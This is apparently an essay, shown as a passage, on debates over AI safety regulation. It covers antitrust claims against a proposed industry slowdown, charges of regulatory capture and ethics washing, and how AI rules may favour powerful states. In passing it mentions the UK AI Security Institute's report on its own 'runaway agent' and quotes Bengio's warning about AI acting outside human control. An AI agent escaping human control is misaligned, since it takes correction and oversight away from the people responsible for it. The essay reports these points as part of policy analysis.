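Training would continue throughout. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it learning to make models safe. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to Amodei because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

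Sacks replied within a week. According to Erickson, he told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He also denied that METR, a non-profit that Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Erickson adds that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic, fund much of the movement that wants AI regulated. But both funded AI safety work years before Anthropic existed, so protecting the company cannot have been their original motive. The overlap in funding is a better argument for choosing independent evaluators than for having none.

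### A safety agreement or a cartel

On 18 September, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on press reports and public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief said that its joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun some weeks earlier.

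The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the responses as acceptance. They argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. They want an injunction and triple damages. They do not claim that the companies invented the danger, so they could win even if every safety concern is sincere. But several executives can publicly favour slowing down without having agreed to do it, and the complaint contains no internal documents or meeting minutes.

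The two sides describe the effects of joint restraint differently. Amodei says it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The plaintiffs say the companies would improve their products more slowly, at their customers' expense, and Sacks sees such restraint as a cartel with government approval.

The disagreement is hard to settle by asking who profits. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $20 billion to release their next models six months early, purely to keep up with each other. If both go ahead, neither wins customers from the other, but customers get better models sooner. If both agree to wait, each saves $20 billion. If the models were dangerous, the agreement would also protect people who never bought them. But the companies would save the same amount if the models were harmless, so the savings aren't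 evidence either way.

American courts are unlikely to accept safety as a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that agencies are allowed to weigh safety benefits against lost competition.

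The Chamber, a business lobby, asked its experts whether safety cooperation between AI companies needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers had already proved that their incentives would not protect the public, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance.

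An antitrust exemption has little support elsewhere. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" but support safety talks under a suitable structure. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes the exemption companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow waiver. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the law already allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). If Miller is right, companies could share test results or agree on security standards now, and would need new legal protection mainly for an agreement on speed, the most suspicious part of the plan.

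Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. But the two requests are consistent if competition itself makes AI dangerous, because either a law or an agreement among the companies could then slow the race.

Amodei's November essay relied more on legislation. A law that binds every frontier company avoids most of the antitrust problem, since competitors don't have to make agreements with each other. It is still open to the charge of regulatory capture, which Sacks repeated. A critic who rejects private agreements as cartels and laws as regulatory capture ought to explain what kind of restraint would be acceptable.

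### Replies to the entry-barrier argument

If leading companies wanted regulation to keep out competitors, they should mostly be asking for binding rules, but several have preferred something looser. On 29 September, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An accord like this does not keep any startup out of the market.

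Not all of the companies want to slow down. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that they could form a cartel like the oil exporters', partly because Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one. A company that stayed out could win customers while the others waited. This risk makes a private cartel less plausible, but it also gives the companies that want to slow down a reason to seek a law that would bind Meta too. In November, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Anthropic in asking for strict limits, which makes it harder to argue that incumbents simply oppose binding rules. Their conduct on actual bills will be better evidence than these appeals.

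Accusations of capture can also be a lobbying tool, as Wei and colleagues suspected. Some people use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for cases where an industry alleges capture to defeat a rule that would cost it money. Andreessen's firm owns stakes in startups that new rules might burden, and Ng and Sacks have also invested in AI companies. LeCun worked for Meta while it published open-weight models. These interests do not make their arguments wrong, just as Amodei's shares in Anthropic do not make the case for testing wrong.

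The views people held before they had so much money at stake help in judging their motives. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and Thierer was arguing against internet regulation well before anyone proposed to license AI models. But Amodei changed his mind about slowing down when Anthropic had the most to gain from the change. Karpf notes that the company was then in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. The change also came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, so its timing fits either a commercial motive or a concern about safety.

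A rule that benefits incumbents may still be necessary, and legislators can often fix one that burdens newcomers too heavily. They could exempt small developers, raise the rule's computing threshold as computing gets cheaper, or pay for tests with public money. These fixes are less useful for open-weight models, because what people can do with a downloaded model doesn't depend on the developer's size.

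## The case that safety talk lets companies avoid accountability

Free-market critics such as Andreessen and Sacks fear that safety rules will be too strict and will act as entry barriers. Another group, mostly scholars and campaigners who study discrimination, labour and surveillance, suspects what capture theory calls corrosive capture, and fears that talk of safety will produce rules that hardly bind anyone.

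Critics argue that safety talk shapes regulation before anyone drafts a law. If everyone agrees that the question to settle about AI is whether a model is technically safe, the companies that build models become the leading experts on their own regulation. Legislators then have less reason to ask who owns the technology, whose work and data went into it, or how much of the market a few companies should control.

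### Who counts as an expert

*AI Safety* (Deepak P., 2024) gives the example of an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to gender or race. The software may have no bug, because nobody told it to look for such links, and nobody has hacked it. The system could pass a safety programme of quality control and red-teaming, in which staff attack their own system to find weaknesses. The applicant could complain, but would need evidence that only the system's owner has.

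Deepak P. lists three kinds of openness that would help: publishing the code and training data, stating what the system is meant to maximise, and giving reasons for each decision. The safety initiatives of late 2023 asked for hardly any of this. President Biden's executive order required developers to share safety results with the government but not the public.

The same article suggests that the safety movement had already pushed the EU's AI Act away from protecting people, but its evidence is the wording of a press release. The Act as adopted still treats AI used in hiring as high-risk and requires human oversight. Later events support the critics better, because the rules the EU has postponed are the high-risk ones.

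Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, ask who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power, and who thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate the risks and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he compared to the risks of routine living, and people could argue about that number because it was public.

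AI developers now test their own models and also choose the results that would make them stop. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism". Companies borrow terms such as "safety case" from engineering without the fixed standards that gave them meaning. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about military AI, where they think an arms race with China has become an excuse for using unreliable systems.

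The complaint about standards is well founded, because developers' safety frameworks rarely contain numerical limits on risk. A legislature could set a limit today, but no developer could convincingly show that its model met it. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network.

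### Ownership, labour and data

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, makes the broadest version of the argument. Its main report, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), traces the industry's structure to the discovery, around 2012, that models improved greatly with more data and computing power. The large technology companies already had plenty of both, as well as the customers, so research that depended on size suited them. The startups that seemed to challenge them in 2023 soon depended on their backing, OpenAI on Microsoft's and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's. The institute's *Executive Summary* argues that the question is whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful.

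*The AGI Mythology*, a chapter by the AI Now Institute, argues that promises and warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence in all areas, have much the same effect. Both make AI look immensely powerful, which attracts investment and supports the idea of a race with China. Both also give people with technical skills more standing than people who know the places where AI is used, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use it.

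Some of this case rests on the belief that AI is much weaker than its makers claim. The chapter cites a survey from early 2025 of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Since AISI's hacking tests of 2026, it has been much harder to dismiss warnings as advertising. But the AI Now Institute also writes that its case holds "whether or not the technology even works well", and it is right, because a company whose product is as powerful as it claims will be harder to hold to account than one whose product works badly.

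Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, is the best-known individual critic. In June 2023 she said there was "no evidence" that AI was close to malevolent superintelligence "or ever will be", according to Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023). She co-founded the AI Now Institute and remains its chief adviser, according to the institute, so her agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

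Whittaker has a moral objection that does not depend on this forecast. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she argued that some talk of existential risk implies that a risk is not large enough to matter until it endangers the most privileged people. She told Context that meaningful regulation would have to come from demands by those most at risk, and she favoured privacy laws and labour organising. Even before a laboratory has results from its tests, privacy laws can limit what data companies gather and unions can bargain over how employers use AI.

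Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, also rejects the free-market critics' favourite remedy, open-weight models. She agrees that they are useful, for example to a company that cannot send confidential data to a cloud provider. But building and running AI at scale still takes huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and a few companies control most of it. Downloading a model makes someone less dependent on one company's chatbot, but it leaves the industry as concentrated as it was.

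In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the people building AGI use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. They also argue that seven overlapping ideologies drive the attempt to build AGI. TESCREAL is an acronym for these ideologies, which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and which Gebru and Torres trace back to Anglo-American eugenics. Their engineering argument is that engineers test a product against its intended use, but AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can specify the conditions under which it has to be safe. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

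The history is weak evidence about whether the danger is real, because a warning can be true wherever it came from. The engineering argument is stronger, and the EU ran into the same difficulty when it tried to sort general-purpose models by use. Testers can still look for particular abilities, such as hacking, and finding them matters a great deal, but they can't certify that a general model is safe just because it passed.

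If governments acted on this argument, they would write stricter rules than most safety laws contain. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, and MIRI, an organisation that warns of human extinction. The two differ on almost everything, from who is in danger to what a good future would look like. Yet both accept that some AI should not exist, since MIRI wants governments to halt or strictly limit AI development and DAIR defends the refusal to build harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev also warn that some critical scholars are fatalistic too, seeing harm as so deeply rooted that regulation looks futile.

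### From ethics washing to "anti-regulatory AI"

Critics suspected companies of using good causes to keep regulators away even before ChatGPT. After a series of scandals in 2018, technology companies began to promote voluntary ethical principles and technical fixes for bias. Rodrigo Ochigame argued in 2019 that this drew attention away from binding law. For example, a debate about whether police should use facial recognition could become one about whether they should buy an "unbiased" version. Critics call this ethics washing, meaning that a company advertises its principles to look responsible while carrying on as before. To prove this, they have to show that the principles haven't changed what the company does, which is often difficult.

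Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, avoid this difficulty by asking how a protective technology affects a company's legal position. They do not claim that the technology fails to protect people, which they say is a separate question. Both are affiliated with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on making AI safe, so they are not attacking safety research from outside.

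Yew and Judge take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied file-sharing services such as Napster in 2003. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law and changing it. He treated computer code mainly as a way to avoid a law, and lobbying as the usual way to change one. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies can use technology to do both.

Avoidance means designing a system so that existing law does not apply to it or is hard to enforce. Synthetic data, which computers generate, is their clearest example:

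1. A company trains a model on text or images made by people, some of it copyrighted or personal.
2. The model generates new text or images.
3. The company, or another one, trains a second model on this output.

The US Copyright Office has refused copyright to works without a human author, so a company that trains a model on AI-generated data can argue that nobody owns the data and that it needs no permission to use it. It can also argue that privacy law does not apply, because it generated the data instead of collecting it and the data describes no real person. Critics call this practice "copyright laundering". Adobe, for example, promoted its Firefly image generator as designed not to infringe copyright, but according to Yew and Judge, up to 14 per cent of Firefly's training data may have been AI-generated.

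The same technique can also protect people. For example, a hospital that shares invented patient records exposes fewer real ones. The legal manoeuvre may also fail, because the lack of copyright in the second step does not determine whether the copying in the first was lawful. Yew and Judge mostly describe arguments that companies can make, rather than showing that courts accept them.

Encryption can similarly both protect people and help companies avoid accountability. In 2018 Google and Mastercard agreed to match encrypted records so that Google could learn whether people who saw an advertisement later bought the product in a shop. Google stressed that neither company could see the other's identifiable customer data. That protects shoppers, but the deal also gave Google more detailed knowledge of them, and companies can argue that encrypted data falls outside privacy law.

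Companies do not always succeed in avoiding accountability. In 2021, Google told the EU that some privacy techniques would make it hard to meet the AI Act's proposed dataset requirements, because Google would not have direct access to the data. It wanted the Act to prioritize these techniques, but the final text contains no explicit exemption for them.

Change means using technology to influence laws that do not exist yet. The main example is model evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Companies present these as rigorous enough to support voluntary "if-then" commitments, under which a developer adds specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified level of ability. But when legislators propose binding duties, companies say the science of evaluation is too young to support them. In a 2024 comment on SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest models, Amodei wrote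 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called the science "nascent" the year before. The next step is to fund more research, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and delays a binding one.

Companies may have an innocent reason to prefer their own tests to legislation, since they can revise a test every few months, whereas a bad statute may last for decades. But anyone who sincerely argues that it is too early to legislate should change their mind once the tests improve. Amodei has, and now wants mandatory testing. Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance that its safety policy would not "disrupt availability of our products", which suggests that the policy requires little sacrifice. However, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026.

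Open-source releases can influence legislation too. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final Act largely does, except for banned and high-risk uses and some transparency duties. Companies therefore benefit from a loose definition of "open source", and Meta has called its Llama models open source, which others dispute. Yew and Judge make a related argument about alignment, the work of getting models to follow human intentions. If companies emphasise that AI can supervise other AI, regulators may overlook the people who label data and test models, and it may become harder to say who is liable when an automated check fails.

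None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The EU granted the exemption Google wanted, but many others valued open-source software, and Yew and Judge do not show that the EU acted because of Google's request. Their paper is most useful as a warning to legislators, who should ask which legal duties a company will escape by using any safety technique.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

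Many critics add that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is already harming. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Before the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, more than 100 experts, human rights organisations and unions wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak about harms such as management by algorithm and inaccurate profiling, according to Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*. The AI Now Institute says concern about existential risk has "often eclipsed" such harms in policy fights.

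Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online survey experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be. In the third experiment, participants gave all three ratings.

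The existential headlines worked as intended. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Change in the first or second experiment | Change in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
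| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values, adjusted for the number of hypotheses, give the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Only the impact rating fell, and that fall narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read. These results are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines make the public care less about bias or job losses.

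The study is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, because participants saw five headlines once. It also cannot show what legislators do. Respondents can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends a month on bioweapons can't spend that month on hiring software. *AGI Hype* frames the distraction claim as one about policymaking resources, and testing it would require records of hearings, staff time and amendments. When the University of Zurich announced the study, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

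Warnings of extinction may be the wrong message for campaigners, even if they don't detract from other causes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have failed to keep people mobilised, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health.

Government action so far gives little support to the claim that talk of catastrophic risk distracts from everyday harms. Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height, and the AI Now Institute itself praises the order's controls on the government's own use of AI. In 2025 California passed a law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots. Legislators might have done more about everyday harms if catastrophic risk had not competed for their attention, but there is no obvious sign of this.

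The later AI summits provide a rough test. If talk of extinction had been crowding out other issues, those issues should have received more attention once it faded. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* describes how the summits' focus moved from safety to "action" and then to "impact". But *Beyond Impact Lingo* (Deshmukh and Samdub, 2026) found that at India's 2026 "impact" summit, companies' old vision was expressed in their critics' vocabulary, with terms such as "accountability" and "democratization". Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* concludes that sessions on societal impact were never central at any of the summits and now seem to have been sidelined.

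Much else changed in those years, including the American government, so this comparison can't establish the cause. Still, it suggests that the critics are right that companies avoid accountability but wrong to blame safety talk, since who was invited seems to have mattered more than the topic.

### Testing and liability as common ground

Many safety researchers reply that the two sets of concerns call for much the same laws. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the Zurich experiments to support this view. An outside evaluator with proper access to a model can check both whether it shows racial bias and whether it helps with bioweapons. Liability is broader still, because it can cover both wrongful medical advice and cyberattacks without legislators having to decide which matters more.

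The AI Now Institute is closer to this position than the tone of the debate suggests. It criticises the companies that fought SB 1047, although that bill dealt with extreme risks. It also criticises SB 813, a California bill from 2025, arguing that companies could certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to protect themselves from lawsuits. Safety advocates made a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft federal bill.

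Testing makes companies accountable only if outsiders learn the results. Yew and Judge point out that the UK's AI Security Institute has often kept its findings private, citing security and intellectual property. It has since published detailed results on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's models and a frank report on its own accident, but it still depends on developers for access.

The overlap has limits. Tests of a general model reveal little about how one employer's hiring software treats applicants, so someone also has to inspect the software in use. Liability does not help a rejected applicant who can't find out why the system rejected them. Neither measure addresses the pay of the workers who label training data, which Whittaker raised in the speech Fortune reported, or the ownership of data centres. The AI Now Institute looks to unions, antitrust enforcement and bans on the most harmful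 uses to address those problems. Some safety advocates would support some of these measures because they regard concentrated power as a hazard in itself. But a company can sincerely support independent testing and still oppose all of them.

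## The case that AI rules serve the most powerful states

Many governments outside the richest countries worry more about what the United States, its allies and China gain from AI rules than about what companies gain, which is the main concern of free-market critics and accountability campaigners. These governments suspect that a few states will build the most capable systems, decide which uses are too dangerous for everyone else, and justify this in the name of safety.

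The suspicion that AI rules serve the most powerful states starts with who owns the computers. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions (clusters of data centres) with GPUs, the chips that run most AI. The United States and China together had 49 of these regions, and all other countries had 52. By another estimate, the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. A government without such machines can rent a foreign company's model or download an open-weight one, but it has very little AI if rules close off both routes.

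American policy gives these governments some reason for suspicion. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026) quotes the 2025 US AI Action Plan's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and describes the plan's offer to other countries as membership of a gated alliance on American terms. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for less than three weeks in June 2026, and the EU lost access that Anthropic had offered it only days before.

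### Securitisation

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how governments turn an ordinary political issue into a security issue, a process it calls securitisation. Someone with authority declares that something valuable, usually the state or its people, faces a threat to its existence. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that it could not otherwise justify, such as acting in secret or suspending normal procedures. If it does not, the declaration remains only a "securitising move".

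The theory is compatible with the threat being real. It focuses on who gets to declare an emergency and what the declaration lets them do. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to keep issues in normal politics, where people can argue about them openly.

The British government seemed to provide a clear example in February 2025, when its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reports that the institute would now focus on risks such as cyberattacks and fraud. Maginative's *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks* adds that it would not prioritise bias or free speech, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

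Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that, in English, safety means preventing harm in general, whereas security usually implies an enemy. A biased benefits system has no enemy, so a focus on security leaves it out. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* points to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. By contrast, the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the new name reflects a broader mandate that covers both safety and security.

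The institute's later work suggests that its focus narrowed less than critics feared, except on bias. For example, its 2026 report on its own runaway agent was about an accident rather than an attack. In the theory's terms, the change of name was at most a securitising move. It brought no obvious emergency powers, since the institute still depends on developers for access to their models. Kyle also justified it partly as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy", which is not how governments usually talk about threats to their existence.

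The American case fits even less well. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" without adding "security". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, in effect accusing his predecessors of securitisation. But the centre's new tasks included assessing adversaries' AI systems and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The second task is better evidence for the state-power argument than either name change, because a former safety institute is now assigned to work against other countries' rules.

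### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries under international oversight. Ahmad argues that this programme, Atoms for Peace, let the United States decide who could be trusted with knowledge and cut off anyone who disobeyed. Pakistan, which spent decades under American sanctions over its nuclear programme, learned that expertise "was leased" rather than shared. Ahmad thinks the United States is now offering AI chips and models on the same terms.

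The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 wrote a similar bargain into law. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they would get help with peaceful nuclear energy, and the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though all five still have nuclear weapons.

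Some supporters of strict AI rules see the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) also draws lessons from the treaty, but notes that states with nuclear weapons or a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions, and that any member can leave, as North Korea did in 2003.

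The nuclear comparison fits best for proposals in which a group of advanced states controls the supply of chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and notes that such a "club" risks dividing countries into tiers, as critics say the nuclear regime did. One such proposal, Chips for Peace, is explicitly modelled on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits broadly, and together withhold essential inputs from countries that did not take part.

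For poorer countries, a ban on frontier AI could be a worse deal than the NPT. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still generate electricity in other ways, but one that gives up a model that can find flaws in software also loses a tool for writing software, and perhaps for teaching and medicine. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make a related point about AI's generality in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Excluded countries also have not received anything like the NPT's promises, and a government that restricts access on its own authority owes them nothing in return.

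Horowitz and Kahn also doubt anyone could enforce such a ban. They call the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. Chips come closest in AI, but smugglers move them, rivals can learn to make them, and anyone can copy a trained model once it is public. The value of AI also rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not. A country a few months behind the frontier therefore still has most of AI's capabilities. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might change this. Their claim that AI is "not a weapon at all" is less convincing now that a model can break into a hardened company network for $168.

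The comparison with non-proliferation, which holds back the countries that are behind, fails for proposals to slow the leading developers down. Such pacing would hold back the countries that are ahead and, if it worked, give everyone else time to catch up. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took such proposals seriously at the UN in September 2026 but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". It would become gatekeeping if developers in the leading countries stopped releasing new models while those countries' armies and intelligence agencies kept using them.

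Nuclear history also suggests that a one-sided offer may fail. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and shared an interest in stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. According to the study, the major powers are unlikely to be near such an understanding about AI.

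### Who gets a seat

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI counted which countries had joined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit. Seven countries had joined all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none. The count measures only membership, and a country can sign a declaration without having had much say in it. Still, it is hard to call these rules global when most countries had no part in any of the initiatives.

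In response to this kind of complaint, the UN created a scientific panel of 40 experts from different regions and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented a report there on AI's opportunities and risks, which it had completed in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Delegations came from 163 countries, and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

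Attendance has therefore changed a great deal, but the rules have not. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the chairs saw countries converging:

- AI is promising if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
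- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Hardly anyone would object to these, and none of them requires a developer or a government to do anything. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) traces this to the inclusion of every country, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. The next session, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities.

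At the Security Council in September 2026, the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China had announced its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July, with 29 founding members and 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries. Poorer countries may well benefit from the training, but the organisation could also extend China's influence, so Ahmad's suspicion of American generosity should apply to China too.

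Poorer countries also disagree on what they want. At the UN, 128 delegations raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). But Barbados wanted rules that every state had been able to shape, Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia", and Argentina promised not to regulate pre-emptively. Poorer countries' objections thus range from being left out of safety rules to the rules themselves. According to a report from Fudan University, these countries are likely to cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, rather than form a bloc.

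### When rivalry removes rules

Powerful states have often wanted fewer AI rules, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a doctrine called the Regulation Sacrifice, which holds that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could, so a country should win the race first and deal with the risks afterwards. Senator Ted Cruz expressed this view in 2025 when he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

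Abiri sees a narrower version in China, where the final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement but kept political controls on content. He admits that this evidence is circumstantial, because Chinese officials deliberate in private. He argues that international rivalry makes each power wary of limits that might bind it more than its rival. By his account, the Bletchley Declaration's only binding commitment was to meet again.

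This looks like securitisation, except that the exceptional measure is the removal of ordinary rules. According to Abiri, it makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects all three. On the first, he cites Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers and where the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The MMLU result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores of two models that both approach full marks can't differ much. A lead of a few months may also be worth more now than in 2025, since AI does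 a growing share of AI research and a small advantage could compound.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can help an industry, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. That overstates the standards' role, since both companies also had a lot of direct government support. His case against the third assumption is better. If rivals acquire the same dangerous capabilities within months, a country that scrapped its safeguards gains a brief advantage but is left with a lasting vulnerability. A government that cared only about its own citizens would want to screen orders for synthetic DNA, whatever China did.

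Events in 2026 complicate Abiri's account. Once models became good at hacking, the Trump administration set up voluntary testing and restricted who could use some of them. Chatham House notes that the government was now regulating powerful AI "in a way that it previously indicated it wouldn't". Rivalry seems to make governments resist general laws while seeking control over particular models. Both practices leave officials free to decide case by case, which suits a powerful state but does little for people who need predictable protection.

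### Dangers that cross borders

Defenders of international limits reply that some dangers threaten every country, even those that will never build a frontier model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the Security Council in September that AI acting outside human control was a danger that "none can contain alone". A country without its own AI industry still has banks and hospitals whose software a model could attack, and it may have fewer specialists to repair the damage. If limits keep such models away from criminals, that country may benefit more than the United States does.

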